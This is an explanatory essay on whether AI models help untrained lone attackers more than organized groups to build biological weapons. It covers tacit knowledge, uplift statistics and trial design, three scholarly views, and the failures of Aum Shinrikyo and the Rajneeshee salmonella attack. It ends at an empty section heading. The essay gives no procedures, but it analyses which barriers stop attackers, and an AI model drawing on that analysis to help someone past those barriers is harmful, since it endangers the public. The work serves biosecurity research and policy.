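# How much AI helps decentralized low-skill attackers compared with organized groups

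## What uplift, tacit knowledge and organization mean

In AI safety research, uplift is how much better a person or group performs with AI than with only other resources, such as the internet. The term could apply to any task, but researchers often use it for dangerous ones, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They want to know whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes someone more likely to succeed, and whom it helps most. It might be an untrained person working alone, who has no teacher or colleagues to ask. It might also be a group that already has trained members, money and equipment, because such a group can act on good advice.

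AI developers use estimates of uplift when they decide whether to release a model, and governments have begun to require safety evaluations. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California that require public reporting. Uplift also depends on the kind of AI. An agent carries out computer tasks itself, while a chatbot gives advice that helps only if the person is able to carry it out.

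### Instructions and the ability to carry them out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. Riding a bicycle is an example. A physicist can write down the rule for staying upright, which is to steer toward the side on which the bicycle is falling, but a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off. The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that someone who can ride a bicycle may have no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance.

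Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A skilled person relies on many small movements but attends to the result, and notices the movements only through it. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses. Someone can film and list the movements, and the list may help in training, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. Any instruction leaves learners something to work out by their own effort. Polanyi thought the same of judgment. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student learns to apply it at the bedside. Tacit knowledge therefore includes the ability to see that something has gone wrong, as well as the ability to move one's hands correctly.

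The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. They needed contact with people who already knew how. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, later divided what they were learning into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that somebody could write down but has not. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may simply not realize what the learner needs to hear.
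- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balance on a bicycle. Science could in principle describe it, though a description does not train the body.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is a master baker: a machine can take over much of the work, but the judgment of what counts as an acceptable loaf depends on shared standards that nobody has managed to spell out.

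The know-how of a working team is narrower than what Collins meant by collective knowledge. Much of it is relational knowledge spread over several people. For example, one person knows how to run an unreliable machine, and another remembers why last year's attempt failed. Some is shared habit, such as when to stop and check. A newcomer can read every document the team has produced and still lack most of this. Collins stresses that his three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, so a beginner who fails may not know which was missing.

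AI could supply these kinds of know-how to different degrees. Relational knowledge seems the easiest to supply, because a model may have learned the missing detail from an obscure text, and a beginner can ask a chatbot follow-up questions that a manual can't answer. The beginner still has to know what to ask. For bodily skill, a chatbot can describe a movement and comment on mistakes, but the person still has to practice. When an agent completes a computer task by itself, the user's skill matters much less.

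People disagree about how much tacit knowledge even simple laboratory work requires. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of pipetting, which means moving small volumes of liquid with a very precise dropper. The instruction in a written protocol may be to do it "gently", but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the instrument, and students sometimes need more than fifty attempts. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic hand-eye coordination and knowledge of the tool are enough for the vast majority of solutions. Neither offers measurements, and only experiments with beginners can show how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is for a particular task.

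### Two variables in one comparison

Discussions of misuse often compare low-skill individuals with organized groups. A low-skill actor is a person without relevant training or experience who attempts an attack. An organized group has members in distinct roles, leadership, money and a way to pass on what it learns. The comparison therefore mixes two differences, skill and organization. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a "low-skill, lone actor with limited resources", which adds money as a third variable, since individuals and groups can each be rich or poor. Leaving money aside, skill and organization give four combinations.

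| | Little or no organization | Strong organization |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | An untrained person with nobody to ask | A group with leaders, funds and assigned roles, in which no member knows the technical task |
| High skill | A trained specialist who works alone | Trained specialists with leaders, funds and colleagues who check and pass on one another's work |

If AI helps untrained individuals more than groups of specialists, it might be replacing either training or colleagues. Replacing training would also help a well-funded group of amateurs, while replacing colleagues would also help the lone specialist, who may be much more dangerous than the lone amateur. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to hold one variable constant, for instance by comparing trained and untrained people who all work alone. A trial that recruits individuals and sorts them by education can show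 something about the effect of skill but nothing about the effect of organization.

Decentralized actors are individuals or small cells who act without shared leadership, training or funds. The term refers only to organization, and some of these actors may be highly skilled. Skill is specific to a task. An excellent programmer can be a beginner in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological materials). A group can employ scientists who have never performed the step it needs, as some historical weapons programs did. In trials, a novice is a participant with little or no experience of the task, but the limit on experience varies by study, and some novices may have a biology degree.

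### Measures of uplift

Researchers disagree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful use by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, but some trials find none, and an estimate of uplift can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer for this reason.

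When the outcome is success or failure, there are three common ways to express AI's effect. Here, *p*₀ is the success rate without AI and *p*₁ is the rate with it.

- The risk difference, or absolute uplift, is *p*₁ − *p*₀, in percentage points. "Risk" is the medical term for the probability of any outcome, good or bad.
- The risk ratio, or relative uplift, is *p*₁ / *p*₀.
- The odds ratio is [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

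Odds are successes divided by failures, and they are close to the probability only when the event is rare. Teaching material from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, gives examples from caffeine trials. When 5 out of 65 people had a headache, the risk was 0.077 and the odds were 0.083. When 130 out of 165 were still awake, the risk was 0.79 and the odds were 3.71. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio can badly misjudge the size of an effect when the outcome is common.

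In an invented example, AI raises a novice's success rate on a difficult task from 2% to 8%, and a trained team's from 50% to 75%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 | about 4.3 |
| Trained team | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3 |

The novice's odds of success go from 2/98 to 8/92, and the team's from 50/50 to 75/25. The novice gains more by ratio, whether we compare odds or probabilities. In percentage points, the team gains about four times as much. Over a hundred attempts each, AI adds 6 successes for novices and 25 for teams. Who gains more therefore depends on the measure, and so does whether AI narrows the gap between them. The team starts out 25 times as likely to succeed as the novice and ends up about 9 times as likely, but its lead in percentage points grows from 48 to 67.

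This is partly arithmetic, because a team that already succeeds half the time can at most double its rate, while a novice who succeeds 2% of the time has room for a fiftyfold increase. The risk ratio shows a larger effect for the novice if one counts successes, but a larger effect for the team if one counts failures, since the team's failure rate falls by half and the novice's falls only from 98% to 92%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping success and failure just gives its reciprocal.

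Whether two groups benefit equally can depend on whether the benefit is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both groups gain 5, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by only a third in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if the treatment and the group characteristic both affect the outcome, the size of the effect must differ between groups on at least one of these scales. Training and AI presumably both raise the chance of success. If so, one group must "gain more" from AI on at least one scale, so showing only that the gains differ establishes very little.

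Percentage points are better than ratios for estimating how many attacks will succeed, when combined with the number of novices and teams that make the attempt. Ratios show how fast the danger from one kind of actor is changing, and they tend to vary less across populations with different starting rates. But success is rare for novices, and *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* warns that a ratio given alone can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting medical trials, calls for both measures.

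### How to read a controlled trial

A randomized controlled trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI, then compares their results. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly across the two groups, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the AI. The meaning of that difference depends on the resources available to the control group, the people without AI.

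Most uplift researchers want to measure what AI adds to the resources people already have, so they usually give the control group internet access. Suppose the novice in the example would succeed 1% of the time with no resources, 2% with the internet, and 8% with the internet and AI. A trial whose control group had no resources would show an eightfold gain, but part of that gain would come from information that any search engine could have found. If both groups had internet access, the gain would be fourfold. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists with experience of such trials and found that control groups vary a good deal. Some are restricted to basic internet search, while others are given human experts or different software.

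It is also hard to keep an internet-only group from using AI. One of the specialists remarked that a control patient in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. Control participants who cheat usually make the measured uplift too small. Participants who are given AI may also barely use it, or use it badly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends first comparing participants by assigned group, which measures the effect of having access, and reporting the effect of actual use separately.

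Uplift is the difference in success rate between a group using a new AI model and a control group, so it can stay small while the danger grows. If next year's control group can use this year's chatbots, a new model may raise the success rate by only a percentage point or two, even though that rate is higher than ever. One specialist called this a "boiling frog" problem. The success rate in each group therefore matters as much as the difference between them.

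Statistical significance is the term readers most often misunderstand. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* notes that when the *p*-value is higher, the effect may be absent or the study may have been too small to detect it. A nonsignificant result is therefore not evidence that AI made no difference.

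If a trial had 100 novices in each group and its results matched the invented success rates exactly, 2 novices would succeed without AI and 8 with it. AI would have quadrupled the success rate, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, which is not significant. If the same trial had 100 trained teams in each group, 50 would succeed without AI and 75 with it, and the *p*-value would be below 0.001. Someone who looked only at significance would conclude that AI helps teams and does nothing for novices.

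The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative. For the novices, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 13 percentage points, so the trial is compatible with no uplift and also with a success rate several times higher. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods, for arguing that an effect is negligible. In an equivalence test, the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and then checks whether the data rule it out.

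Comparing gains between groups takes still more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that it takes about four times the sample needed to detect an overall effect, and advises testing the difference between the gains directly instead of testing each group alone. Few trials can be that large. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their specialists, the median had 110 participants, fewer than the 200 novices in the invented trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies altogether, on the grounds that conditions vary too much, and prefers close description of what volunteers do. That is sensible with a handful of volunteers, but it cannot show who gains more, because that depends on the size of two effects.

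Even a large trial covers one task, one set of models and the people who agreed to take part. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so they rely on students or professionals with different motives. They also have to choose a single route to the goal, so finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

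## Three answers to who gains most from AI

People who study misuse disagree about who gains most from AI, and their answers fall into three groups. The leveling view is that AI helps the unskilled most and narrows the gap between them and the skilled. The barrier view is that a lack of tacit knowledge, organization and materials still stops the unskilled, whatever information AI provides. The amplifying view is that AI adds most to the danger from people and groups that are already capable. Some writers hold parts of more than one view. Most of the argument is about biological weapons, and it began long before large language models.

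### The older debate about deskilling

*The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (Vogel, 2013) defines deskilling as the idea that producing new biological agents or materials may no longer require complex skills and know-how. In the 2000s, people began to associate this idea with synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer, ideally from standard parts. Some of the field's supporters advertised deskilling as a benefit because more people would be able to invent things, while others saw danger in this. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 called the field a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" and therefore on one of the main barriers to biological weapons. That same year, the US National Security Council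 forecast that barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling.

Jefferson and colleagues thought these forecasts rested on a misleading picture of the science. Researchers in professional laboratories were still struggling to make standard parts work together, and even if they succeeded, the work would require skill. Engineers build aircraft systematically from well-understood parts, but a member of the public can't build an airliner and fly it.

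Vogel describes a 2012 London workshop where two speakers set out the opposing models. Gerald Epstein, of the US Department of Homeland Security, presented the "biotech revolution" model, in which the threat grows rapidly as information, materials and equipment spread around the world. The sociologist Paul Martin presented the "biotech evolution" model, based on case studies that followed some technologies for 20 to 30 years. In those studies, a biotechnology innovation typically took 35 years to mature and become useful.

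Vogel sides with Martin. One of her examples is a 2002 experiment in which virologists in New York made a virus from commercially available materials. The materials were fairly easy to buy, but the virologists had more trouble with one reagent and succeeded only after they had learned how it should look when it was ready. People who hadn't learned this failed to repeat the experiment, even with the materials and the written protocol. The 35-year figure is weaker evidence about attackers because it comes from commercial products, which have to be reliable enough to sell, and an attacker might settle for something much less reliable.

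*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes an awkward position for synthetic biologists. If engineering methods overcame the need for tacit knowledge, the field would deliver what it promised, but outsiders could misuse it more easily. The field would be safer but less revolutionary if tacit knowledge still mattered. A company that sells an AI model as a laboratory tutor for beginners has much the same problem.

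### The case that inexperience is a weak defense

The fullest recent argument on the leveling side is *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The paper objects that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. It arranges the skills on a scale and estimates how long each takes to learn.

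| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures that have documented remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

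Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier to novices, who seldom have a mentor. But they argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills. Training material for these skills is widely available, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. Plenty of people already have the skills. US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition to engineer biological systems. If a government relies on attackers' inexperience for protection, a few months of practice could remove that protection.

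Scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience estimated the times in the table. Their experience qualifies them to make these estimates, but it may also lead them to underestimate how much a beginner has to learn. Vogel cites the science historian David Gooding's observation that once scientists master a skill, they stop mentioning it when they describe what they did.

The iGEM example is also ambiguous, because Jefferson and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same competition. Senior academics give the teams considerable guidance, and students with biological training tend to do the central laboratory work. One student who had hoped for laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics and then apply them. Both accounts can be true, because young people can become competent quickly when somebody competent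 supervises them. An amateur attacker usually has no such supervisor, and iGEM doesn't show whether a chatbot can do that job.

The SecureBio argument has another weakness as evidence that AI narrows the gap between unskilled attackers and organized groups. If beginners can learn basic skills in weeks from courses and videos, AI can't add very much to those skills. It would have to help with other things, such as choosing a workable plan or finding out why an experiment failed. Jia and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that poor hands-on skills would cancel the benefit of good advice. This answers an objection to the leveling view, but the size of the benefit still needs separate evidence.

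Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, go further and argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security because they are based on the assumption that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge at all. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, explains their reasoning. Knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, so Brent and McKelvey divide the supposed tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could describe each one. They conclude that models can describe the main "elements of success", including how to obtain materials and carry out technical procedures.

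Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who attacked Oslo and Utøya in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training, but he used online sources to teach himself to make explosives and dealt with repeated practical problems. They consider this chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

Breivik showed that a persistent amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher. But he worked without AI, so his case isn't direct evidence about uplift, and he is well known partly because he succeeded. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living organisms, which change with their surroundings and with how people handle them. Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate, but a novice might not think of the same questions or be able to act on the answers.

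The strongest trial result for the leveling view comes from work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet and outperformed experts on some tests.

### The case that know-how and organization still stop amateurs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, is the political scientist and economist most closely associated with the barrier view. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), she drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that lack of specialized knowledge was the greatest obstacle to making such weapons. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, her later article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, applies the argument to AI. Since the 1980s, she writes,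 people have expected one technology after another, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, to remove the need for expertise. Meanwhile, weapons programs kept having trouble with know-how, management, and fitting the stages of a project together.

In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the expectation survived because of a habit of thought borrowed from nuclear weapons. A nuclear program depends on materials that are very hard to get, so analysts got used to asking who could obtain them. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so analysts concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. Most of the old state programs also ended decades ago, which left few practitioners to correct the mistake, and even some of those practitioners made it. She recalls asking a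 former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could produce a weapon, and he told her it was easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind.

On this account, even a correct written procedure is incomplete, because it reflects the equipment, supplies and habits of the laboratory that produced it, and people elsewhere have to adapt it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in the New York virologists' laboratory learning to make their difficult reagent. He succeeded there but could not repeat it in Belgium, possibly because the water was different. If a trained scientist can fail after a year of personal instruction, a novice with a chatbot may well fail too, although the novice might be attempting something easier.

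She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as laboratory tips, since some of it belongs to whole teams and tends to disappear when they break up. A weapons project needs different skills at each stage, from production to dissemination, and a failure at one stage can ruin the earlier work. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because covert groups protect themselves by keeping their members apart, which prevents them from learning from one another.

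The instructions a model gives may also contain serious errors, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that someone without training in the subject can't spot them. Olvera also doubts that a model can teach laboratory skills just because it has read the entire internet, since people learn them from mentors at the bench.

The best reply is that AI differs from the technologies that produced the earlier false alarms. CRISPR is a tool for people who already know how to use it, while a language model can also explain how to use such a tool. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that a model can tailor its explanation to a non-expert and mention variables the user did not know to ask about. A search engine can't easily do that. So the failure of earlier predictions is a reason for caution about new ones, but a weaker reason than if AI were only another piece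 of equipment.

Much of the historical evidence also comes from states that wanted large quantities of a dependable weapon. It reasonably suggests that a lone amateur could not make such a weapon, but it is weaker evidence that an amateur could not make anything dangerous.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that people treat each new technology as if it took the danger of biological weapons from zero to 100. She thinks they should ask how much it helps a particular user, whether that is nothing, half a percent or 10 percent. She does not rule out that AI could contribute to such a weapon, but she wants the uplift measured, and so do people on the other side.

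### The case that the partly trained become dangerous first

Supporters of the amplifying view accept the barrier view's point about bad advice, but conclude from it that the people to worry about most are those who have some expertise but lack a particular piece of knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself says that experts are better placed than novices to interpret what a model tells them, though they still have to check it in the laboratory. Someone with some training can describe a problem precisely, notice when an answer looks wrong, and may need help with only one or two steps. *Bio hazards*, an article on AI and biological risk, names Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, as one of many researchers who are especially concerned about people with some expertise.

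An invented example shows why partly trained people might become dangerous before novices do. Suppose a project requires five pieces of knowledge. A novice lacks all five, and a partly trained person lacks only one. An AI model supplies each missing piece correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the project. The partly trained person then succeeds with probability *r*, and the novice with probability *r*⁵.

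| Reliability of the AI (*r*) | Partly trained person | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% |

When *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the partly trained person gains 30 percentage points and the novice gains about 8. From 0.6 to 0.9, the partly trained person gains another 30 points and the novice gains 51. The amplifying view would be right about the earlier models and the leveling view about the later ones. A trial that tested only novices when *r* was 0.6 would find that most failed, even though the partly trained were already succeeding more often than not. This is what people mean when they say novice trials give a late warning.

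The example leaves out physical skill, materials and organization, which are what the barrier view is about. It also assumes the model is equally reliable for everyone. If trained people catch some of its errors, their lead is larger than the table shows.

The warning matters because AI companies have tied safety decisions to what less skilled people could do. Anthropic, for instance, said it made one precautionary decision because it could no longer confidently rule out its most advanced model helping people with basic backgrounds in science and technology to develop such weapons. This standard may cover some people who are partly trained, so a company using it would act earlier than one that waited for complete beginners to succeed.

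Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents. He expects language models mainly to let more people do what experts can already do, and design tools to raise the limit of what sophisticated groups can do. He therefore supports the leveling view for language models and the amplifying view for design tools, though he expects the distinction to weaken as language models make design tools easier to use. In 2023 he called most of these risks speculative.

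One objection to the amplifying view is that the most capable people have the least to gain from AI. The host of Hear This Idea said that a tool adds little danger if it helps ten people who could already have made the weapon, and that it matters for people who could succeed only with it. This is a good argument against concentrating on the very best experts, but a weaker one against watching people with a degree and a few gaps in their knowledge, who may be just short of success.

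### Where the views part

The three views imply different explanations of why amateurs have so rarely succeeded. AI could change that quickly if they mostly lacked guidance, but the change would be slower if they lacked working teams and hands-on experience. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, can support either explanation. The cult failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant might have helped the scientist past some of the mistakes, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats the cult as an example of bad organization. Perhaps few amateurs have even tried, in which case the record is weak evidence for any of the three views.

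A second disagreement is whether advice can turn into skill. The host of Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an automated helper that would look at a dish of cells and say whether they were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that sort of judgment and thought a human would always have to be involved. Chatbots can now examine photographs, so researchers can test this. Sandbrink expects AI to help little with muscle memory, but thinks it could supply even knowledge that is normally spread across several specialists. So far, AI has helped less in real laboratories than on computer tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that AI did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, partly attribute that result to wrong advice,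 and report that newer models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

There is little direct evidence on who gains more. According to *Bio hazards*, the field lacks good data on whether AI is likelier to boost experts or novices. An earlier version of Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* criticized the usual tests for overlooking uplift to both groups. Skill at using AI may also matter, not just skill in biology. The team behind the novice trial is particularly interested in "AI power users", who are good at getting help from models regardless of how much biology they know.

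Agents could make the dispute about advice less important, since a beginner and an expert might get similar results from them. In biology, an agent would also need laboratory equipment it could control. Sandbrink argues that advances in laboratory robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill, and that agents able to divide up and direct scientific work could let a small group do what once took a large team. That would weaken two of the barriers, the need for hands-on skill and the difficulty of coordinating a large team in secret. The group would still have to obtain materials and notice when the equipment or the agent had gone wrong.

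Finally, many weak attackers might do as much damage as a few strong ones. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 attackers, nearly all of them untrained. At the American rate for 2022, ten years of biology graduates come to about 1.3 million people, which would include one or two attackers. Each of these graduates would have to be about 230 times as likely to succeed as other attackers for the two groups to carry out the same number of successful attacks. In the invented example above, the partly trained person was about 120 times as likely to succeed as the novice when the AI was right 30 percent of the time, but only one and a half times as likely when it was right 90 percent of the time. Large numbers of novices would therefore matter more as the AI improved, unless the barrier view is right and their chance of success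 stays close to zero. Sandbrink adds that more people may try if AI makes success look achievable. However, a trained attacker may do far more harm with one success, and the assumption that trained and untrained people are equally willing to attack is only a guess.

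## Why past biological and chemical weapons projects failed

The belief that amateurs can't make biological weapons rests largely on a few projects from before 2002, which had no help from AI chatbots. If those projects failed for lack of information, AI might have removed the obstacle. AI would have mattered less if they failed because nobody had the practical skill, or because the leader heard only good news. Projects can also fail for lack of judgment, materials, or enough time and privacy to keep trying. Most of these projects lacked several of these things, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

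### Aum Shinrikyo's resources

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological weapons program the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. The group had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars running in Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. After this humiliation, Asahara seems to have decided that the cult should bring about the apocalypse itself.

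The most detailed account of what followed is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. According to Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, apparently nobody had questioned these leaders in detail about the biological program before. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

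Aum had much of what a lone amateur lacks. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built facilities for them. The head of its biological program had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

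Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed no one. Cult members who accidentally exposed themselves to what they had produced also stayed healthy. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources and dedicated, highly motivated personnel, and infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism is difficult.

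Aum's chemical program did better than its biological one. The cult made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, but the group wanted to start the apocalypse, so this was only a partial success. Cult members also killed a man in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent, in December 1994, but most of their attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical weapons failed.

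### One cult, two results

Both programs had the same leader, money and secrecy, so bad management alone can't explain why only the biological program failed. Something about the biological work must have made it harder for this group.

Danzig's explanation is practical skill. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Aum's lead biologist had the wrong training, because he was a virologist and the program depended on bacteria. The cult therefore had less relevant skill than an outsider might infer from its members' degrees.

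The two programs differed in more than skill. The study also found that what the chemical program needed was readily available on the open market, so materials were part of the difference. Aum pursued the two programs in parallel and came to rely on the chemical one after the biological one failed, which gave the chemists more time and a larger share of the leader's attention. Danzig's remark about recipes applies only to people with suitable training, so it doesn't imply that an untrained person could have done the same work.

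Poor judgment hurt the whole enterprise. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span that gave little thought to technical difficulties. Its members were fascinated by plasma guns and the idea of giant mirrors in space, and several of them visited an archive in Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. Their scientific training did not reliably help them tell workable plans from fantasies.

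Management also contributed to the failures. Top leaders took part in the daily work, even driving the trucks, so orders passed through few people. But according to CNAS, these leaders often exaggerated the progress of their favorite projects to please Asahara, who therefore allocated money with a false idea of what was working. An AI adviser might have given the scientists better answers, but it could not have made the leaders report their progress accurately.

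Aum also shelved its weapons programs several times out of fear of the police, although police action was only occasional and Danzig's team called the pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". In the fall of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological program did not restart until 1992. Danzig concluded that paranoia is an important source of disruption in such projects.

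Aum persisted despite these setbacks. *Study*, a Fox News report on the research, quotes its argument that "terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Persistence was key to the sarin attacks, and Aum could keep trying because it had money, followers and years in which the police mostly left it alone. An individual with a job and a small apartment could be just as determined but would have fewer chances to fail and start again.

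### Why several causes of failure make uplift hard to judge

Bleek judges that the cult's biological program faced several obstacles, any one of which would probably have been enough to make it fail. This matters for estimating what AI would have changed.

Suppose a hypothetical project has to get past four independent obstacles and has a 20 percent chance of getting past each. Its overall chance of success is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If AI removed one obstacle completely, the chance would rise fivefold to 0.8 percent, but that is an increase of less than one percentage point, and almost all such projects would still fail. If AI removed two obstacles, the chance would be 4 percent. AI could therefore give a group like Aum real help and still leave it very likely to fail.

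Real obstacles are not independent, however, because poor judgment can spoil every stage of a project. An adviser who improved that judgment might also help at every stage, so Sandbrink's suggestion that an AI assistant could have helped Aum's lead scientist avoid some mistakes is plausible. But he would have had to ask the right questions and accept unwelcome answers, and Aum's history gives little reason to expect he would have done either.

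Bleek thinks the failures had as much to do with the cult's incompetence as with the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be more competent. This is a problem for the barrier view, because a failure caused by an erratic leader is little evidence of how an organization with a sensible leader would do. Asahara himself blamed the task, and came to suspect that American officials exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time on it.

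### The Rajneeshees and a smaller aim

A decade earlier, another religious group had succeeded in making people ill with bacteria. In 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, contaminated food at restaurants in a nearby town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The plotters did not win control of the county. Commentary's *Learning to Love Anthrax* describes how the security scholar Christian Enemark compared this case with Aum and the 2001 anthrax letters, and uses the comparison to question whether the threat of bioterrorism is as great as people suppose.

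The Rajneeshees were well organized but only modestly skilled. Their commune had leaders, funds and its own medical service, and one of the plotters was a nurse. They had nothing like Aum's scientific staff, yet they hurt far more people with biological agents than Aum did.

The Rajneeshees did better than Aum mostly because they were attempting something much easier. They wanted to make voters sick for a few days, while Aum wanted to kill on a vast scale. Any claim that amateurs lack the know-how for biological weapons needs to specify the amount of harm, because skills that are inadequate for mass killing can be enough to make people sick. Jia and colleagues are right that the easiest route to some harm requires only basic skills, and Rosenau is also right that mass casualties require much more.

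### Al-Qaeda's interrupted effort

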